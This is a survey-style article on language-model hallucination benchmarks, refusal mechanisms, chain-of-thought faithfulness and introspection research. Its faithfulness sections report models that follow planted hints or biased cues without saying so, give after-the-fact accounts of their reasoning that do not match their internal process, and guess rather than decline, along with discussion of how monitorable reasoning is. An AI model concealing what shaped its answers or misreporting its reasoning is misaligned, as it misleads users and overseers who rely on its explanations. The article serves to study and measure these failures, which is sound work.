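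The evidence that test scores *cause* models to guess is also indirect. The survey of ten tests shows that guessing raises scores, and developers plausibly train for higher scores. But all developers face the same leaderboards, and their models behave very differently. On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. Developers evidently have a lot of freedom to choose how readily a model declines to answer, and some used it before anyone changed the scoring.

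### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found part of the mechanism by which the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model declines to answer questions. They identified features, which are patterns in the model's activations that correspond to recognizable concepts, and worked out which features strengthen or weaken others. One group of features leads the model to say it can't answer, and this group is active by default when a user asks a question. Other features, which respond to names that appeared often in training, suppress this group.

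When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it recognizes the name, its default of declining to answer switches off, and it answers "basketball". The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the default stays on and the model replies that it has no information about him. To test whether the features for a known answer caused the difference, the researchers artificially activated them while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then answered that he played chess.

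This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Its familiarity with Karpathy had apparently switched off the refusal without supplying a correct title. If other models work similarly, users should be more suspicious of an obscure detail about a famous person than of an answer about someone unknown, because the model is more likely to decline questions about unknown people.

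It's uncertain how far this extends. Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of Anthropic's smaller models in 2024, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The default refusal presumably comes from post-training, since a model trained only to continue text would be unlikely to write "I can't answer" after a question.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

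Missing knowledge is only one reason to decline. For *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta combined 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones a model should not answer directly. The latter include:

- questions whose answer nobody knows
- underspecified questions, such as math problems with necessary information removed
- questions with a false premise
- questions that depend on personal opinion
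- questions whose answer may have changed since the model's training

In a test of 20 models, larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Models with additional training in step-by-step reasoning were 24% worse on average. They were worse even in math and science, which such training focuses on. A carefully written instruction made models decline more often but did not solve the problem.

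The effect of reasoning training makes sense given how it usually works. The model practices on problems that all have an answer, and it gets a reward when its final answer matches the key. It gets nothing for declining or for being wrong, as on a test scored by accuracy. After training on thousands of solvable problems, a model may well fill in a number that a problem leaves out and carry on.

Reasoning helps a model recall facts. Jackson and colleagues measured GPT-5's accuracy on AA-Omniscience as 28% at its lowest reasoning setting and 41% at its high setting. Models that reason can also decline to answer. GPT-5-mini reasons before it answers, and it declined most of the questions in SimpleQA. The AbstentionBench results are therefore better evidence about the rewards developers used up to early 2025 than about reasoning itself.

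### AA-Omniscience from November 2025 to October 2026

The instructions in AA-Omniscience allow models to decline a question by admitting a gap in their knowledge, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Yet Jackson and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 models they tested in November 2025 attempted at least 65% of the questions, and all but three gave more wrong answers than right ones.

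The leaders have changed several times since then:

| | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| October 2026 (version 1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

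Here too, subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 right and 31 wrong in November 2025. GPT-5 got 39 right and about 49 wrong.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead later that month, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its hallucination rate at 88%, as high as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash reached 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. Both models nearly always guessed when they lacked an answer.

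With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google then removed nearly half of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and lost less than one right answer per 100 questions. In figures that Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, which means about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, or about 22 wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Jackson and colleagues' April figures, but it gave about 37 wrong answers per 100, so its net score was only 20.

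In Jackson and colleagues' September figures, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had a hallucination rate of 1%. In the March figures, no model with about one billion parameters had an accuracy above 7%. A model of that size can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question.

The best model also depended on the subject. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, was 16th overall but 7th in science, engineering and mathematics. The subject rankings compare models by net score, so a model could rank first without being good enough to rely on.

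### Why the latest scores are not comparable with earlier ones

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, so most models score lower even though they have not changed. An earlier update, in August 2026, changed the grading of several tests, including this one, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this raised scores slightly.

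Claude Fable 5.1's net score went from 43 in September to 46 on the new version, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 44 to measure a month's progress. Even on the original questions, Grok 4's accuracy was 39% in November 2025 and 41% in March 2026, so a gap of a point or two between models is weak evidence that one is better.

If developers have trained their models on the questions that Artificial Analysis has made public, this does not seem to have inflated scores much. When version 1.1 came out, the net scores of the 86 models tested differed by an average of only 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

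### Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon lead on opposite measures. Fable was the most accurate model on the test, at 68%. Together with its net score of 46, this implies that it answered 22 of every 100 questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 10. When it didn't answer correctly, it therefore gave a wrong answer about 69% of the time (its hallucination rate).

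Argon's accuracy isn't given among the leading figures, but its net score was below Fable's 46 and its hallucination rate was 4%, so its accuracy was under 50%. Per 100 questions, Argon thus gave at least 18 fewer right answers than Fable, but it gave only 2 to 4 wrong answers. Fable is the better choice for a user who can easily check the answers, and Argon for someone who will act on them unchecked. With three points deducted per error, Argon would score higher than Fable unless its accuracy were below about 13%.

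Gemini 4 Carbon comes closer to combining the two strengths. Its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. That is 9 fewer right answers than Fable, but also 17 fewer wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into an overall ranking of models. Kalai and colleagues want headline scores like this one to penalize guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in this ranking and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The formula now penalizes guessing, but it can also lower the score of a model like Fable for learning a fact. Suppose Fable learned the answer to one of the ten questions per 100 that it now declines or only partly answers. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, which adds 0.10 points to its overall score. Its hallucination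 rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, which subtracts 0.11. Its overall score would fall slightly even though it made no new mistakes, a flaw the net score doesn't have.

### Training models to decline

Extractive systems learned to decline questions by training on the tens of thousands of unanswerable ones in SQuAD 2.0. To train a language model to decline, developers first have to find out which questions that particular model can't answer. *R-Tuning* (2023) compared a model's answers with the correct ones, then added a statement of certainty to the questions it got right and one of uncertainty to those it got wrong. Models trained on these examples also expressed uncertainty on other kinds of tasks.

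*TruthRL* (2025) changed the reward in reinforcement learning. The model gained one point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and got zero for declining to answer. This reduced hallucinations by an average of 28.9% across four tests, compared with rewarding correctness alone.

The number of right answers lost to such training depends on how well the model can tell which questions it will get right. For example, a model might be able to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and be trained with a penalty of three points per error. If its confidence is 40% on every question, it should decline them all, and the user loses all 40 right answers. If it can instead separate the questions into 50 that it gets right 78% of the time and 50 that it gets right 2% of the time, it should answer only the first 50. The user then gets 39 right answers and 11 wrong ones, which is one fewer right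 answer and 49 fewer errors than if the model had answered every question.

Real models fall between these extremes. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of SimpleQA questions when the question stated no scoring rule. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so declining had lost it about nine right answers per 100 questions. GPT-5-mini declined nearly twice as often but lost only about six.

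## Explanations of the model's own reasoning, 2023 to 2026

A language model writes its chain of thought the same way it writes any other text, so the steps can be convincing whether or not they accurately show how the model reached its answer. If they are accurate, a reader can check the steps as well as the answer, as doctors could with MYCIN's rule traces.

Researchers often treated these steps as an explanation anyway. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, pointed out that checking a model through its written reasoning assumes that the reasoning is faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

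### Biases missing from the explanation

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They added cues to the prompt that pushed the model toward an option without giving a good reason to choose it, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models chose that option more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the cue and argued from the subject matter instead. In another test, the models justified answers that were biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias. The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the experiment as a test of a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. The results contradicted that picture.

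Radhakrishnan and colleagues repeated the tests for two of these biases on an early version of Anthropic's Claude. The biases lowered the model's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when it reasoned in writing and by 10.5 points when it saw sample questions and answered directly, so written reasoning gave no protection against them.

A bias can also affect the answer by changing the reasoning. If a user suggests option B, the model may write an argument for B and then follow it. The argument helps produce the answer, but it doesn't mention that the user's suggestion led the model to argue for B.

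To limit this, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model split each question into smaller ones and answer those separately, without seeing the original prompt or the user's suggestion. For example, "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" becomes one question about each band. With this method, the biases lowered accuracy by 3.6 points instead of 11.3, but accuracy without any bias also fell, from 86.0% to 81.8%. When the model split the question but answered everything in one continuous text, the biases lowered accuracy by 16.0 points, so the benefit came from hiding the suggestion while the model answered the smaller questions.

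### Cutting and altering the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it has written. They used an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

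In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% but left the question unchanged. The model continued from the altered reasoning, calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows five of the eight sets. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning.

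| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

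The model relied heavily on its written steps on algebra problems and hardly at all on easy science questions. On logic problems, these steps often changed the model's answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model extra computation without any content, and accuracy did not improve. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning probably came from the meaning of the steps rather than from information encoded in their phrasing.

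Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. This makes sense if the larger model could already answer more of the questions without written steps.

These tests measure whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, which is only part of faithfulness. A model might work out 24% of 30% internally and also write out the same calculation. Cutting the text would not change the answer, even though the text described the calculation correctly. An answer can also depend on written steps that omit a bias. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not independently observe the model's internal process to compare it with the text.

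### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic later made such a comparison for a simple sum. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using the same method with which they had found its default refusal. The model used two sets of steps in parallel. One estimated the total at roughly 92, while the other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total had to end in 5. Together they gave 95.

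When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the researchers found a different method inside the model. Like Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud, the description could have come from the training text. People also sometimes give mistaken accounts of their own reasons.

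Other models also use unusual methods to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a procedure similar to turning the hands of a clock. If these models' explanations described carrying the 1, those explanations would be wrong, as Haiku's was.

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer. If it had written out the column addition first, it could have used each written digit in the next step, and its explanation might have been largely true. The example is therefore strong evidence against trusting explanations that users ask for afterward, but weaker evidence against trusting reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

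### Planted hints and reasoning models

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which have extra training in step-by-step reasoning, by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate a more complete explanation.

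These percentages depend on correctly identifying the cases where the hint changed the answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) showed that answers can also change by chance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answers in the second run, those 16 changes would have looked like uses of the hint.

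Suppose a hint changes 40 answers and the model mentions it in 20 of those cases, so the true rate of mentioning it is 50%. If another 15 answers change to the hinted option by chance, and the model doesn't mention the hint in those cases, the measured rate drops to 20/55, or 36%. Anthropic's 2025 study corrected for random guessing among all the options. METR argued that this correction might be too small, because a model that has ruled out some options guesses correctly more often. The published rates may therefore be somewhat low.

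### Twelve open-weight models

Young extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted option after a hint in words. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

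By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ and OLMo-3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

The results also depended on the kind of hint. The table compares Sonnet's results with those of a second grading method, which searched for key phrases and sent any reasoning without them to a panel of three language models.

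| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key lists it | 79.4% | 88.4% |

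According to Sonnet, models were least likely to acknowledge following a professor or their own supposed earlier answer. These are ordinary influences, whereas a leaked answer key is unusual enough that a model might be more likely to mention it.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model version and grader instructions may also have differed. The higher figure is therefore little evidence that the model had improved.

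The acknowledgment rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) combines the two by multiplying the share of runs that follow a hint by the share of those that don't acknowledge it. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B followed hints in 44.6% of runs and failed to acknowledge them in 31.7% of those, so it followed hints without acknowledging them in about 14% of all runs. Seed-1.6-Flash also did so in about 14% of runs, because it acknowledged hints much less often but followed only 22.4% of them.

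That study also compared hints in the user's message with hints in material that a software tool returned to the model. All 15 models were more likely to follow a hint without mentioning it when it came from the tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. An explanation may therefore be less complete when the influence comes from a retrieved document than when it comes from the user, whose words the model is expected to address.

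### How the grader changes the rate

The two grading methods disagreed most about the hint that gave a professor's opinion, with rates of 97.3% and 53.9% for the same reasoning texts. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young attributes most of the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. A model might write, "The professor says B, but let me work it out," then argue from chemistry and choose B. A phrase search finds the mention of the professor and counts the hint as acknowledged. Sonnet may not count it, because the text presents only the chemistry as the reason for the answer.

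For the professor hint, the phrase-and-panel method counted 883 cases as acknowledged that Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened twice. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the 2,034 cases. This is hardly more than chance, because two unrelated graders with these rates would agree on

0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 = 53.7%

of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain. Here it is (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537), or 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

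The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with phrases and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth with phrases and panel and third with Sonnet.

A mention is enough for a reader who only needs a warning that the professor might have influenced the answer. But if the hint changed the answer and the text gives the chemistry as the reason, the explanation is wrong. Young had no human judgments to check the graders against, and the panel was given at most 4,000 characters of each text, much less than many models wrote. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same grading method.

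### What the final answer leaves out

A reasoning model's final answer may include a short explanation separate from its chain of thought. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the chain of thought and the final answer for words associated with each hint. Among 10,506 answers that matched a hint, these words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the chain of thought in 55.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

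OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 final answers. Qwen3.5-27B used such words in its reasoning but not in its final answer in just 19.6% of cases.

The search probably overstates how often the model acknowledges hints in its reasoning. For the hint about an earlier answer, "consistent" counted as a match, and that word can appear in any long discussion of evidence. The search found matches in the reasoning in at least 72% of these cases, but Sonnet judged that the reasoning depended on the hint in only 35.5%. Final answers are also shorter, so they contain fewer matches by chance. Because the prompt asked the model to choose exactly one answer, a brief reply could leave out every reason, including the hint.

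Training may also widen the gap between a model's reasoning and its final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers mostly reward the final output and shape the reasoning only through its contribution to that output. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading the chain of thought revealed far more about a model's behavior than reading only its actions and final outputs.

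### Incomplete or unfaithful

All these tests treat an explanation as unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model performs so many calculations at once that no readable list of steps could include them all. They applied other tests of faithfulness to chains of thought that had failed the hint test on questions requiring several steps. In some models, more than half passed another test.

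A low rate of acknowledging hints does not prove that the rest of the explanation is false. A chain of thought can omit a professor's hint and still contain a calculation that the model used. But if the hint changed the answer, the omission is serious for someone who wants to know why the model chose that option.

METR tested whether models omit less from their written reasoning when they need it to reach the answer. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be deciphered, such as one that gave it as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR also asked each model to give a clue's answer without writing any steps first.

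In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out steps, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR thought it might have mislabeled even these three.

The result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which showing the steps is enough. METR illustrates this with an invented chain of thought for the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In it, the model attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, then calculates 16 + 7 = 23 and gives that answer. This counts as faithful under the relaxed definition because the arithmetic is there, although the story about the dream is false. Under the stricter definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues. METR's evidence that necessary calculations appear in the text is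 therefore much stronger than its evidence that models disclose where they got them.

METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. It recognized 99.3% of the runs with clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written steps, so an influence can be detectable even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. But the runs without clues used easier problems and different prompts, which may have helped o3 tell them apart. At these rates, if only 1% of runs involved a clue, about four-fifths of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

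### Disagreements that the experiments have not settled

Researchers disagree about how much monitoring a model's reasoning depends on the model needing to write out its steps. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) gave eleven models clues in the form of several kinds of puzzle. No model silently followed a clue in more than 30% of runs for any kind of puzzle, even when it could have deciphered the clue without writing anything. The paper suggests that training may have made writing out the steps a habit. If so, different training could weaken the habit, whereas a model that needs the steps would lose accuracy if it stopped writing them.

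The set of problems that require written steps is also shrinking. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that, without written steps, the strongest models can do tasks that would take a person about three minutes of reasoning, and that this limit is growing exponentially. Deciding whether to agree with a professor falls within that limit, so METR's findings on difficult clues do not extend to many everyday influences on an answer.

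Some evidence suggests that, for simple hints, a model settles on using the hint before it starts to write. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on models' internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. This fits the view that some of the later reasoning justifies a choice already made, though an early prediction doesn't prove that the choice is final.

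It is also unclear how well hint tests work on newer models. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 used planted clues much less often than earlier models, which made its existing tests less informative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* argues that such tests have not stopped working. METR had a similar problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so it urged the models to use them. That produced enough cases to study, but a model told to use a clue may also be more likely to mention it.

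*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures faithfulness without planted hints. It maps which written steps logically support each later step, then measures how much the model's predictions also depend on other steps. If the fourth step follows from the second alone but the model's prediction of it also depends on the third, that extra dependence counts as unfaithful. Answers with more of this extra dependence tended to be less certain, but they were not consistently more likely to be wrong. Readers therefore can't assume that a correct answer has a faithful explanation.

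## Reports on the model's own states and behaviour, 2024 to 2026

People also ask models what they would do in a hypothetical situation, or what is happening inside them. Accurate reports would be useful because developers can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. But a model can make up a plausible report from its training text, so the better experiments check whether a report contains anything an outsider could not have known.

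### Predicting the model's own answers

Binder and colleagues trained two models to predict how the first would answer hypothetical prompts. Lindsey reports that the first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence that a model has some access to itself that other models lack.

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argued for the simpler explanation that a model predicts another model better the more alike they are, and every model is most like itself. Suppose a model correctly predicts 50% of the answers of a less similar model and 60% of the answers of a more similar one. If it then predicts 65% of its own, that may only continue the trend. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity explains.

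Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but he attributes this to their using the same learned concepts for the prediction and the answer. A model asked whether it would answer "yes" to a question could start working out its answer and report the result. He prefers to call this self-modeling because it wouldn't require the model to observe its own processing.

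### Habits and preferences learned in training

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models to make risky choices and then asked them to describe how they decided between lotteries. The models described themselves as risk-seeking. This test is coarse because only a few answers are plausible. Plunkett and colleagues made a harder test by training models to weigh several factors using randomly chosen weights, which could not be guessed from common sense. Lindsey reports that the models could state these weights without seeing their own choices.

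Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same design to study when such reports become accurate. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences about one kind of product. For example, Gregor Samsa might give a washing machine's noise a weight of −3 and its price a weight of −1. A machine at 20% of the noise range and 90% of the price range scores −0.6 − 0.9 = −1.5. One at 70% and 10% scores −2.1 − 0.1 = −2.2, so the model should pick the quieter one. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

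Atkinson and colleagues then asked the model for the weights and compared its answers with the weights that best explained its choices. The results are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A 32-billion-parameter model learned to act on the hidden preferences long before it could describe them. Early in training, its choices already followed the preferences well (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, the match between choices and preferences had risen only to 0.92, while the match between reports and choices had risen to 0.83.

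The likely reason is where the model stored the preferences. A network processes text through a series of layers, and the accurate version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. In a separate test on a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers produced much more accurate reports than training all 40. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough.

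The researchers also estimated how much each trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. Across 32 pairs of models, the two sets of contributions had a similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. This is good evidence that the accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices. However, the preferences were simple and the models attributed them to a fictitious character, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot can describe the many habits it picked up in ordinary training.

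### Concept injection

Lindsey's concept injection method, described earlier, inserts the pattern for a concept into a model's activations. To get the pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network and asked in each trial whether it detected one and what it was about.

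Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection. Three match requirements described earlier: the report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the internal state, and the model must not infer it from text it has already written. The fourth is that the model must register that it is in the state before or while reporting it, not merely put the state's content into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose an injection makes a model likely to output the word "love". If someone asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the injection favors that word. The answer would be accurate and would depend on the injection, but the model could give it without recognizing anything. Lindsey therefore asked whether there was an injected thought, and counted a success only if the model reported one before naming the concept.

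Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best choice of layer and injection strength. None of Anthropic's released models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. A "yes" from Opus was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials include an injection and the model detects 20% of the injections with no false alarms, the chance of an injection after a "no" is still 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or 44%.

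In some failed trials, the concept influenced the model's reply but the model did not recognise it. In one trial where Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied that there was an injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model often failed to notice weak injections, while very strong ones made it talk about the concept incoherently.

In another experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, made its reply the single unrelated word "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the word an accident. If he had added the pattern for "bread" to its activations while it processed the sentence, however, it often said it had meant to say it. Adding the pattern only after the reply had no such effect, so the model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations. But it made up the reasons it gave for why "bread" had come to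 mind.

Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed. He used few prompts, and models never encounter injected patterns in normal use. He could verify that a model had detected and named a concept, but not the further details it gave, such as a claim that the thought felt intense. He also did not directly show that the models internally represented their own state, which his last criterion requires.

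### Simpler explanations for the "yes"

Injecting a pattern into a model's activations can make some models more likely to say "yes" to any question, but this doesn't explain all the results from tests of whether models detect injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) describes a test by Godet on the open model Mistral-22B. Injection pushed the model toward "yes" about equally when he asked about injected thoughts and whether 1 + 1 = 3. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1, with unrelated questions that it normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Godet later found that Mistral could still detect injections better than chance when the task did not involve "yes" or "no".

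An injection also makes the model more likely to mention the injected word, which it could do by claiming to have detected a thought about it. To remove this reason to claim detection, Lindsey told the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues tried a prompt that rewarded detection but penalized any mention of a concept, and the two open models they tested still detected injections without false alarms.

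A more basic objection is that the model may notice only that something is odd. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, summarizes an argument by Singh and colleagues that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a change to their input. According to Macar and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found that models could detect an anomaly but often made up which concept it was.

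Lindsey has partial evidence that models don't simply mistake an injected concept for part of the text they are reading. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it in separate trials to repeat the sentence and to say what word it was thinking about. All the models he tested performed well above chance on both tasks. However, this doesn't show that they could tell the concept from the text when judging whether something was unusual.

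*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, argues that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. The best results qualify if it only requires a report caused by an internal change, but they are much weaker evidence if the model must also recognize that the change was internal.

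### Results from open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't modify Claude's activations, so they have repeated the experiment on models with published weights. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed an earlier part of the conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. To detect the injection, the model had to use the traces left in its stored calculations for the earlier text.

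With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's findings. The probability rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The model also often identified which of nine concepts they had injected. With one prompt, it chose "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was correct, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

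The explanation in the document can't be the only reason for the improvement, because the highest accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question combined with meaningless filler text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Injection also raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. It had almost no effect on plain factual questions, so a general push toward "yes" is unlikely, but injection may still affect any answer the model is unsure about.

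Ferrara found that eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could not tell when their internal calculations had been changed. He changed the calculations in some runs and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished changed runs from unchanged ones with a score of 50.07%, where 50% is chance, and his analysis ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points. He also trained one model to report such changes, and it identified nearly all of them, which showed that the test could detect the ability when a model had it.

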